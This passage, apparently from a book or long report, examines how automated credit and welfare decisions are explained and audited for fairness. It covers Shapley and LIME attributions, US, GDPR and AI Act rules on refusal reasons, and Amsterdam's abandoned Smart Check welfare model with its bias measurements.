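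A scorecard of this kind is already a learning system. It is easy to explain because each category adds a fixed number of points to the score, whatever else is in the record.

Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 160. The CFPB accepts two ways of choosing which reasons to give her for the refusal. The lender can pick the items on which she scored furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, or those on which she scored furthest below the average for all applicants.

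| Item | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25 | 40 | 15 | 60 | 35 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 38 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Late payments | 50 | 45 | −5 | 55 | 5 |
| Time at current address | 35 | 34 | −1 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 240 | 80 |

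The main reason is her short credit history under the first method and her use of her cards under the second. Both answers are accurate and lawful, so a lender who gives only one reason can select it by choosing the comparison group. This ambiguity exists even in a model that a clerk can work out by hand.

Because the points add up, the shortfalls also show which improvements would be enough for her to pass. Matching the near-pass average on credit history and card use would gain her 25 + 15 = 40 points, exactly the number she needs. But the lender doesn't have to put the points in the letter, so she can't do this sum herself.

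### Dividing ten points between two problems

Some lenders have moved to more complex models, such as gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees. In these models, the effect of one item on the score can depend on the others, so high debt may not lower every applicant's score by the same number of points.

An invented model, also with a pass mark of 200, deducts nothing for high debt or a short credit history alone, but deducts 10 points when an applicant has both. One such applicant scores 192. Without the deduction she would score 202 and get the loan.

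To find her reasons, the lender might use Shapley attributions, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The calculation starts from a reference applicant with neither problem. It changes one item at a time to the refused applicant's value and records how many points each change costs. The cost can depend on the order of the changes, so the method averages over all possible orders:

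$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ items, and $v(S)$ is the number of points lost when the items in $S$ have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the items in $S$ come before item $i$.

Debt and credit history can change in only two orders. In either order, the first change lowers the score by 0 points and the second lowers it by 10. Each item comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average is (0 + 10) / 2 = 5 points.

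One of the method's attractions is that the two attributions add up to the 10 points she lost. But fixing either problem would restore all 10 points, so she could get the loan by paying off her debt alone. If she saw the attributions, she would probably conclude that paying it off would bring her only to 197, which is still a refusal, and she might wait years for her credit history to lengthen as well.

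LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) would instead fit a weighted sum to altered copies of her application, giving more weight to those closest to the original. The two items in this example have only four combinations. Suppose the original gets a weight of 1, each copy with one item changed gets 0.5, and the copy with both changed gets 0.25. The best-fitting sum then deducts 6.67 points for each problem.

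That figure depends on the weights. If a copy with one change gets weight $w$ and a copy with two changes gets $w^2$, the charge for each problem is $10/(1+w)$, which is 5 when all copies count equally and approaches 10 when the distant ones hardly count. The developer chooses $w$, and nothing in the application determines the right value. With the weights above, the fitted sum also gives the applicant a total loss of 8.9 points instead of 10, because no simple sum can match all four combinations. When there are many items, LIME usually draws the copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different reasons.

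The next table compares this model with two others that would also take 10 points from the same applicant. The LIME column uses the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| When the model deducts points | Shapley, for each problem | LIME, for each problem | Points restored by fixing one | Points restored by fixing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for each problem separately | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 only if both are present | 5 | 6.67 | 10 | 10 |
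| 10 if at least one is present | 5 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 |

The Shapley attributions are the same in all three rows, although the applicant needs to do something different in each. LIME's figures differ, but she could interpret them only if she knew how the developer had set the weights. The direct way to find out what she needs to do is to ask What If, by running the model again with one item changed.

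A person could write the same interaction as a rule that deducts 10 points if debt is high and the credit history is short. A trace of that rule would show that the deduction requires both conditions, which is what the applicant needs to know. An additive model with pairs, like the one for pneumonia, would show the deduction as a separate term. Software loses this information when it reduces an interaction to one number per item, whether a person wrote the interaction or a computer learned it. But the problem matters more for learned models, because they can contain many interactions that nobody wrote down.

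### How faithful and consistent the reasons are

Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo developed a procedure for producing refusal notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues examined this procedure. It first groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors that a letter can name. It then uses Shapley attributions to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile among these factors, and reports those with the largest shares.

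In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy card use together raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley attribution splits the 4 units equally between the first two factors, so a letter giving two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either omitted factor would lower the predicted risk by 4 units, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of the applicant's card use were wrong, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

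The obvious alternative, ranking factors by how much fixing each one alone would help, fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the whole deduction, as in the last row of the table above. Fixing only one leaves the deduction in place, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule to replace the Shapley ranking. They conclude that a lender who uses it must explain why shares of a joint effect should determine which reasons the applicant is given.

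Tests of faithfulness don't settle the matter, because they can disagree too. Suppose the lender whose model deducts 10 points only when an applicant has both problems sends a letter giving "high debt" as the single reason. The comprehensiveness test removes the named factor and measures how much the result changes. Removing high debt eliminates the whole deduction, so the letter gets the best possible score. The sufficiency test keeps the named factor and removes everything else. The deduction disappears again, but this counts against the letter because high debt alone doesn't produce it. The infidelity test checks whether attributions predict how the result changes when inputs change. The Shapley attribution predicts that removing the debt restores 5 points, but removing it restores 10.

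Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves several choices open, which must be made according to the explanation's purpose. For refusals, they see good reason to compare the applicant with people close to the pass mark, because the letter should show where she fell short of approval. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows this comparison, but their example used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every input.

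The choice of comparison group can change the leading reason in a learned model, as it did in the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The late payment was the largest reason for her lower score when she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Her borrowing became the largest reason when she was compared with those whose payment histories were more like hers and who used 27 per cent of their credit on average, although her record and the model were the same.

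This case shows that the reasons can switch, but a simulation can't show how often they switch in lenders' actual letters. The lender's freedom to choose the comparison group is still a concern, because the lender also has an interest in which reason the applicant sees. Shanklin and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Bordt and colleagues that ambiguity in post-hoc explanations lets companies select ones that are hard to contest.

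Even an accurate reason may be weak evidence about the applicant. Late payments, recent applications and heavy borrowing often reflect the same financial trouble, so once a lender knows about two of them, the third may add little. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a way to measure what it adds. Suppose the default rate is 10 per cent among people who share an applicant's record apart from her card borrowing, and 20 per cent among those who also share her card borrowing. The odds of default rise from 0.11 to 0.25, a factor of 2.25, so the borrowing contributes $\ln 2.25 = 0.81$ units of evidence. A value near zero would mean that the borrowing added almost no new information about her, even if it had counted heavily against her in the model.

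Their measure could help a lender justify counting a factor against an applicant, but, as they make clear, it can't replace the stated reason. Regulation B requires the lender to say what lowered the score. If the model lowered her score because of something that was poor evidence, the letter still has to name it, which would at least give her something to challenge.

### American law after 2025

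The CFPB at first insisted that the existing duty still applied to lenders using machine learning. In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) announced a circular confirming that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample checklist if none of them accurately described the real one.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that Russell Vought, the agency's acting head, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The withdrawal does little to change the duty in practice, because the circulars only explained how the agency read existing law. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official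 interpretation of Regulation B still require accurate reasons, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

A final rule of 22 April 2026, described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, went further by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately affected a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call such an effect disparate impact, and the CFPB now holds that the Act doesn't recognise it as a ground for liability. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency adopted the rule as proposed, with effect from 21 July, after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact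 claims.

The rule is being challenged in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations had sued on 29 October. Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

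The rule left in place the duty to give reasons and the ban on intentional discrimination, but these can miss unequal effects in systems that learn. In the learned loan formula, account age may act as a proxy for recent immigration. A letter that gives "age of accounts" as the reason is accurate and may help the applicant. But nobody can tell from the letter that the formula refuses immigrants far more often, because this shows up only in figures for whole groups. The effects test gave people a legal reason to collect and compare such figures. Shanklin and colleagues note that the letters mainly discourage lenders from treating someone worse because of a protected trait. When a formula learns a proxy, nobody may have intended to treat anyone worse.

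### The European right to an explanation

European law reached a similar duty through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision. Even then, people can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, so it was unclear how much an organisation had to tell them.

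The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that didn't fit the refusal, because it suggested her credit was very good.

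The Court ruled that article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula isn't enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, and a company must explain even a complex system. Printing every weight in a neural network would clearly fail this standard, and a MYCIN trace with a long chain of rules might fail it too.

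The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient for a company to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation answers the What If question. It could show the applicant who lost 10 points that fixing either problem is enough, which the Shapley attributions don't show. American law doesn't require lenders to tell her this. But the Court didn't specify which changes a company must consider, so a company could describe a change that the applicant can't make and leave out one that she can.

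She also needs to know that the explanation is true. An expert for the court in Vienna had recommended giving the woman the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU didn't require the company to give her all of this. A company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much she may see. The authority or court can therefore check whether the explanation is faithful, but she may not be able to.

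A credit agency also cannot avoid these duties just because another company made the final decision. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court treated a score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it, in an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA.

The duty to give reasons applies however the system works. The GDPR covers automated processing, whether a credit officer wrote the rules or a computer fitted the weights. If a bank used its three written loan rules to refuse people without human review, those people would have the same right to an explanation as people refused by a neural network.

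### The AI Act's line between rules and AI

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right that does depend on technique. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike article 22 of the GDPR, article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision made by a loan officer who considered a model's score.

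Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed much of the Act in July, kept that date but delayed the rules that classify credit models and similar systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Under the regulation, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. On this wording, someone whom a bank refuses today probably can't rely on article 86 yet, and a bank that keeps its present model unchanged might stay outside it after 2027 as well.

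Under Recital 12 of the Act, AI does not include systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. The bank's three written loan rules would therefore fall outside the Act. A scorecard with fitted points seems to fall inside it, at least on the recital's wording, because people didn't define the points on their own.

Under Recital 12, systems that draw inferences from knowledge that people have encoded also count as AI, so this line doesn't simply separate rules from learning. The 2026 regulation accordingly lists "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" as a category of AI technology. Specialists wrote MYCIN's rules, but it would probably count as AI under the Act because it worked out which rules to apply and combined their conclusions.

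The table shows which of these laws would give a refused loan applicant a right to reasons.

| Who or what decides | Regulation B | GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer alone | Yes | No | No |
| Simple written rules, with no human review | Yes | Yes | No |
| A learned model, with no human review | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the high-risk rules cover it |
| A loan officer who considers a learned model's score | Yes | If the officer draws strongly on the score | Yes, once the high-risk rules cover it |

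One argument for the AI Act's narrower scope is that much of the Act deals with testing, documentation and the quality of training data, and it would make little sense to impose all of that on a program with three rules. This is a weaker argument for limiting the right to an explanation, because a refused applicant needs the same information in every row. That information is also easiest to provide for written rules, where the trace already exists.

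The admissions program at St George's shows how arbitrary the line could be. Systems that select students are also on the Act's high-risk list. If a school used the same program today, its applicants' rights under article 86 could depend on whether a person or a computer had set the 15-point penalty, and accounts of the case still disagree about which it was.

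## Amsterdam's welfare risk model: an intelligible learned model and the problem of fairness

Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected welfare applications for closer investigation, and the city tried to make it both readable and fair. The city measured how the model treated different groups, which a letter explaining a single decision could not have shown.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the same year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood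 as risk factors.

That article comes from an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Even so, such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds that there is still little evidence on how public-sector systems behave once in use.

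### Choosing a model that people could read

Before Smart Check, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to select the applications to investigate instead, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

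Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city preferred this to more opaque alternatives. In its public description of the model, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that staff would be able to see which data had led to a flag.

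The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application and flagged any that scored above 0.56.

A flag led to further review and did not itself decide the application. According to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, an employee first worked through a flow chart of six questions. One was whether the three most important data points clearly indicated that the application was unlawful. The employee then passed the application to either an ordinary benefits officer or an enforcement specialist.

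### How learning produces unfairness that nobody wrote

Someone at St George's had decided to give the program an entry for race. Smart Check had no such entry, but a model can treat groups unequally without one. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by the legal and technology scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is the standard account of how this happens. Four of the ways they describe apply to Amsterdam.

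The choice of target can make a model unfair. A model can only learn to predict what the records contain. Amsterdam's records didn't show who had committed fraud, so the model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which also covered honest mistakes. If one group makes more mistakes because the forms are in its second language, a model with this target will select that group more often, even if its members are no less honest than anyone else.

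Bias could also come from the labels. City employees had decided which past cases counted as worth investigating, and the city admitted that this involved subjective interpretation. If they judged the same irregularity more harshly when the applicant was a migrant, the model would learn to rate migrants' applications as riskier.

Uneven samples can bias a model even if every label is right. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each contain 100 serious errors. Caseworkers investigate 100 people in group A, often on slight suspicion, and find 40 errors. They investigate 60 people in group B, on strong suspicion, and find 36. Errors then appear in 40 per cent of the recorded cases from group A and 60 per cent of those from group B. A model trained on these records will rate group B as riskier, although serious errors are equally common in both groups and caseworkers were more suspicious of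 group A.

Finally, the inputs can act as proxies for nationality. Suppose having four or more addresses on file adds 0.5 to an applicant's total, and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 20 per cent of Dutch applicants have that many. The input then adds 0.20 to the average non-Dutch total and 0.10 to the average Dutch total. Anyone can read the 0.5 from the model's curve, but the percentages describe the applicants and don't appear in the model.

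### What the clients' council objected to

In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council was sceptical from the start, and two more meetings didn't change its mind. In March 2022, it advised the city to stop.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It was also worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

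The city accepted part of the first objection. It removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables and cut the number of inputs. Readability helped the people affected here, since the council could object to year of birth only because the city had told it which variables the model used.

On proportionality, the council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, but the model flagged 408. Even if it had caught every fraud, nearly nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have committed fraud. The model was looking for errors as well as fraud, so these people weren't necessarily flagged by mistake, but this means the city was subjecting many people to extra checks for something less serious than fraud.

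The city argued in the Algorithm Register that a model better than caseworkers at selecting applications would lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. That was a reasonable answer if the model was better, but the city had not yet shown this on live applications.

The city responded less fully to concerns about democratic control. It published a description of the model and assured residents that employees would make every decision, but members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of development. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". His view explains why the city went ahead, but it doesn't answer the objection.

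### Whom the first version wrongly flagged

In 2022, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 per cent more likely than women.

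The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Uneven samples could explain why the model reversed the caseworkers' pattern. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the records would have made Dutch applicants look safer than they were. Other explanations could also fit the figures.

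Whether a model is biased also depends on what one measures. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged people who do deserve investigation. The false-positive rate is the share of people who don't deserve investigation but whom the model flags anyway. Amsterdam used a fourth measure, the false-positive share, which counts the wrongly flagged people as a share of their whole group. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first version, except that it states precision as its opposite, the share of flags that were wrong:

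| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group that fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False-positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% | Dutch |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but unfair to Dutch applicants by precision, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

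The city chose the false-positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it argued that precision focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice is defensible, but the false-positive share can be equal across groups even when the false-positive rate is not. The figures in the table imply that staff considered about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, and 47 per cent of the Dutch. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would show equality. But those mistakes would fall only on applicants who did not warrant investigation, who make up 40 per cent of the non-Dutch group and 53 per cent of the Dutch group. Among these applicants, the chance of being flagged would be 37 per cent for the non-Dutch and 28 per cent for the Dutch.

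All these measures except the selection rate also depend on the staff's judgement of who deserved investigation. If staff tended to confirm their suspicions of migrants, some wrong flags would count as correct, and the model would appear to treat migrants more fairly than it did.

### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement in the table follows from arithmetic whenever groups have different base rates, meaning that the property the model predicts is more common in some groups than in others. It can therefore also occur in models other than Amsterdam's.

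Suppose 20 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B deserve investigation. A model finds 60 per cent of these cases in each group, and half of its flags are correct in each group. For 1,000 people per group, this gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged wrongly | 120 | 60 |
| Precision | 120 / 240 = 50% | 60 / 120 = 50% |
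| Selection rate | 240 / 1,000 = 24% | 120 / 1,000 = 12% |
| False-positive rate | 120 / 800 = 15% | 60 / 900 = 6.7% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model finds the same share of the cases it should find in each. But someone who has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

Equalising the false-positive rates by raising group B's to 15 per cent would mean 135 wrong flags. To keep precision at 50 per cent, the model would also need 135 correct flags, but only 100 people in group B deserve investigation. Lowering group A's rate to 6.7 per cent instead would allow 53 wrong flags and, at the same precision, 53 correct ones. The model would then find only 27 per cent of the cases in group A, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Equal selection rates don't help either. If the model flagged 240 people in group B, as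 it does in group A, at most 100 of the flags could be correct, so precision couldn't exceed 42 per cent.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{1-q}{q} \times r$$

where $b$ is the base rate, $q$ is precision and $r$ is the share of true cases found. For group A this is 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.15. If $q$ and $r$ are the same in two groups but $b$ isn't, the false-positive rates have to differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags at all. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time.

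Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both groups. The theorems show how both statements could be true.

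The theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but they don't show that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, as Lighthouse Reports suggests in comparing the problem to whack-a-mole. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. A perfect one would have no false positives and 100 per cent precision in both groups, and only the selection rates would differ. The conflict is therefore greatest where prediction is poor, as it was in Amsterdam.

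The arithmetic would be the same if people had written the rules. But to adjust the learned model, the city had to choose a measure of fairness, whereas its caseworkers had never had to say which kind of equality they were aiming for.

### Reweighting the records

When Caruana and colleagues found that their model had learned a false benefit from asthma, they could edit the asthma curve. Amsterdam's model had no curve for nationality, whose effect had to come through the other inputs, so the team reweighted the training data instead.

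Here is a simple version with invented numbers. The records contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom were investigation-worthy, and 100 with a Western nationality, 50 of whom were. Overall, 55 per cent were investigation-worthy. To give both groups this share, the team makes some records count for more in training and others for less:

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
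|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.917 | 55 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.125 | 45 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 50 | 1.1 | 55 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |

An input now gains fewer points from being more common among people with a non-Western nationality. The model still doesn't need an applicant's nationality to score an application, but the team could not have made this correction without nationality data during training.

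After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the test data had nearly the same false-positive share, and the city's tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as one would expect from the arithmetic. The team had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Lighthouse also found that full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, were now at a greater disadvantage. The city replied that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

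Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equality between large groups could hide inequality within them. For example, suppose there are two groups, one with a migration background and one without, each containing 100 men and 100 women. The model wrongly flags 10 men and 10 women in the group without a migration background, and 5 men and 15 women in the group with one. The total is 20 in each group, so a test by background shows no bias, although women with a migration background are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as men with one. Testing every combination of characteristics would catch this, but the groups soon become too small to give reliable figures.

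### What happened in the live pilot

The city ran the model on live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. It used the application form to tell people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did.

The bias changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports presents this as new bias in the model, while openresearch.amsterdam calls the city's bias analysis inconclusive.

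The city's reading is plausible, at least for men and women, because the pilot was small. Suppose half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half were men, and 200 of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22 per cent difference would then mean that about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in seven. So the pilot was too small to show whether the model discriminated against women.

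The sources also disagree about whether the model worked. According to the city's evaluation, it selected applications more effectively than the manual process and reduced false positives. Lighthouse found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly more likely than caseworkers to find applications that warranted investigation. The model flagged 26 per cent of applications, whereas the old process had flagged around 7 per cent of people on benefits. These percentages cover different populations, but the difference is large enough to favour Lighthouse's account of the model itself. The checks that employees made on each flag might partly explain the city's more positive result. Lighthouse adds that the model fully replaced the old selection process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

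The makeup of the training data is a good explanation for the excess flags. More than half of the past investigations in the data were labelled investigation-worthy, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. If the score is read as a probability, the limit of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation, but only 7 per cent of real applicants do. The starting odds then fall from 1 to 7 / 93 = 0.075, and the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096. The model would flag an applicant at the limit who had only about a 9 per cent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse points out that the city could easily have fixed the excess by raising the limit, but that this wouldn't explain why the bias had changed direction.

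### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. De Zwart had advised him to do so that month, arguing that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. De Koning and others on the team wanted another 12 months of testing, but he conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city council agreed the following April to stop. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

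Groot Wassink's stated reason was that he could not rule out bias with certainty. Çapkurt, who is also vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, objects that nobody can. In her view, the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise the undesirable kinds. Her objection seems right, because the city could not rule out bias in its caseworkers either. It had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it went back to them anyway. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its human decisions but postponed it several times.

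There is still a case for stopping. A caseworker's bias affects only the applications she reads, while a model applies the same pattern to every application in the city. The Participation Council, which had never claimed that caseworkers were fair, wanted the city to spend its effort on problems such as the cost of living and its own distrust of people on benefits. In the council's view, a fairer way of choosing whom to investigate would not address those problems. Some critics go further and reject this use of algorithms altogether. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime (van Trigt, 2026).

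### What readability could and could not settle

Because the model was readable, the Participation Council could object to particular inputs, staff could check the data behind a flag, and the journalists could build a hypothetical applicant and see how the model scored her. Because the score is a sum, a bias is also easier to locate once someone has measured it. An analyst who knows the applicants' nationalities can split the gap between two groups' average scores into a part for each input, as with the 0.20 and 0.10 for addresses.

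Applicants may have benefited less. Çapkurt notes that Dutch case law requires public bodies to be able to explain to people why they were selected for a check, but she couldn't tell from the published documents whether Amsterdam told flagged applicants why. Even when a model can produce a faithful explanation, the person affected may not receive it.

The curves also couldn't show whom the model wrongly flagged. To find that out, the city needed the outcomes of investigations and the applicants' nationality and sex, none of which were in the model. A reader who searched the 15 inputs for nationality would not have found it and might have concluded that the model was fair. With a similar search at St George's, a reader would have found the problem at once.

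Experiments suggest that this is a common mistake. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2024) compared models that used a protected trait directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped participants recognise the direct bias but not the bias through a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the biased predictions, much as extra explanation did in the "Trust Junk" experiment. Telling participants about the bias or the proxy's link to the trait helped them recognise bias through a proxy and make fairer decisions. In Amsterdam, that information would have had to come from the city's group figures, because the model's explanations didn't contain it.

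Explanations seem more useful to developers, though not for every task. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanations that show which words counted most when a model classified text as hate speech. The explanations helped detect biased predictions, and developers could use them during training to reduce bias, but they were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Amsterdam faced that kind of choice between its original model and the reweighted one, and compared them by counting wrong flags in each group.

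Counting results by group doesn't require a model, readable or not. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had the analysis from December 2025, but the minister called for an investigation only after journalists reported on it in October 2026.
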